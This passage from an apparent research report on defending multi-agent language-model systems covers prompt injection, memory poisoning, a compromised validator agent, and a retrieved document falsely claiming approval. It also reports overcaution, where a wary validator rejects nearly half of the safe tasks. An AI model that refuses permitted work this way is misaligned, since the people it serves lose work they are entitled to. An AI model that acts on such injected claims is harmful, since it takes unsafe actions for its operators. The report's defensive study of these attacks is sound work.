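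Reruns by other teams confirm that systems with these defenses complete far fewer ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The paper presents a competing system, and its adaptation may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage. The choice of policy also affects how many tasks succeed. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), 33.2 percent of ordinary tasks succeeded under the policy from FIDES, compared with 62.5 percent under a policy based on the origin of each piece of data. Attacks succeeded less than 1 percent of the time under both.

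Labels must outlast a conversation to protect an assistant's memory. *ClawMMU* (2026) gives every new note the lowest level of anything that went into it. The shortlist that left out the Tarrow would then have the same label as the web page, even though the shortlist doesn't mention a recall. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes a way to raise a note's level again. It requires confirmation from at least two independent parties through separate verified channels, so three copies of one report would not be enough.

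Labels also have to stay attached to data when it passes from one agent to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to messages between agents. The planner writes its program before seeing any results, so the system needed documentation of the format of every tool's output to complete a reasonable number of tasks.

None of this stops a false claim from influencing a decision that the policy allows, because, as *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) points out, an agent has to read data to make decisions. Suppose the hospital's planner asks an isolated model which of five approved pumps has the best safety record. The false page can change which pump the model names, but the answer will still be one of the five approved pumps. Passing on the source along with the claim is a better remedy here, and it eliminated the aggregators' errors in Wang and Mannby's tests.

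### Checks that no message can argue with

Software can check an agent's final action without considering what led the agent to take it. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested this with four agents in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*. A supervisor passes each task to a researcher, which retrieves documents. A validator reviews the result, and an executor carries out the task on a database of emails.

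The executor requires a token, a signed approval that works only once and for one task. It also checks the proposed action against a policy that lists which actions are allowed on which data. The result of this check depends only on the action and the data involved, so nothing in a retrieved document or another agent's message can affect it.

The researchers used 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe. In the first attack, they replaced the validator with a compromised program that approved everything and held the key for signing tokens. The executor carried out all 24 unsafe tasks without the checks and none with both checks in place.

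Safin and colleagues tested each check separately to find out which was responsible. The token made no difference, and the policy alone stopped every unsafe task. A token shows that the approval came from someone with the key, which this attacker had. The npm registry accepted the altered release of Cline for much the same reason. Tokens should help prevent forged or reused approvals when the attacker doesn't have the key, but Safin and colleagues did not test that.

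The perfect score is weak evidence of how hard it is to write a good policy, because the main policy copied the labels that the researchers used to score the results. They repeated the attack with a policy written without those labels and got the same result, but the same team had written both that policy and the tasks. The experiment does show that a correct rule enforced by software holds even when the reviewing agent has failed completely.

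In the second attack, a retrieved document falsely claimed that the task already had approval. The validator treated this as suspicious and let no unsafe task through, even without the other checks. But it also rejected 49.1 percent of the safe tasks, a side effect of wariness much like the one Peigné and colleagues had measured. Safin and colleagues then added an agent that removed such claims before the validator saw them, and the share of safe tasks rejected fell to 7.4 percent. The validator now approved 4.2 percent of the unsafe tasks, but the policy blocked all of them. The false claims of approval in this test were conspicuous, so the added agent would probably catch fewer of those written by a careful adversary.

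OpenAI recommends a similar approach for products in use. It compares an agent to a customer service worker. Some customers will inevitably deceive the worker, so the employer limits the refunds the worker can give. When ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to an outside party, a check either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation or blocks the transfer. However, Costa and colleagues note that people who see too many such requests tire of them and may approve without reading.

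A policy can't detect when a permitted action is taken for a bad reason. The purchasing agent is allowed to order the rival pump, so the policy would allow an order based on the false recall. The hospital could prevent this with a narrower rule that only an entry in the regulator's database can remove a pump from consideration. But someone would have to think of that rule beforehand, and of a similar one for every other claim that might change an order.

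### What an operator can control

The hospital can apply most of these defences to its own agents, but not to its suppliers'. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. In the first, one organisation governs every agent and can change any of them. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, and none can impose a control on the others. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no central authority, and protection depends on public infrastructure and collective action.

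Checks on actions suit all three situations, because the hospital can enforce them itself whatever the other agents do. Labels are harder to extend to outside agents, because the hospital can't verify them. A supplier's sales agent, for example, might mark a price list as trusted when half of it came from a web page. The hospital could agree on a labelling standard with its suppliers, or treat everything from outside as untrusted and accept that fewer tasks will be completed.

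Published security guidance leaves many of these choices to the operator. Safin and colleagues note that the security project OWASP includes prompt injection and excessive agency among the main risks for applications built on language models. Excessive agency means an agent has more abilities or permissions than its task requires. To follow this guidance, the hospital still has to decide which permissions a purchasing agent needs.
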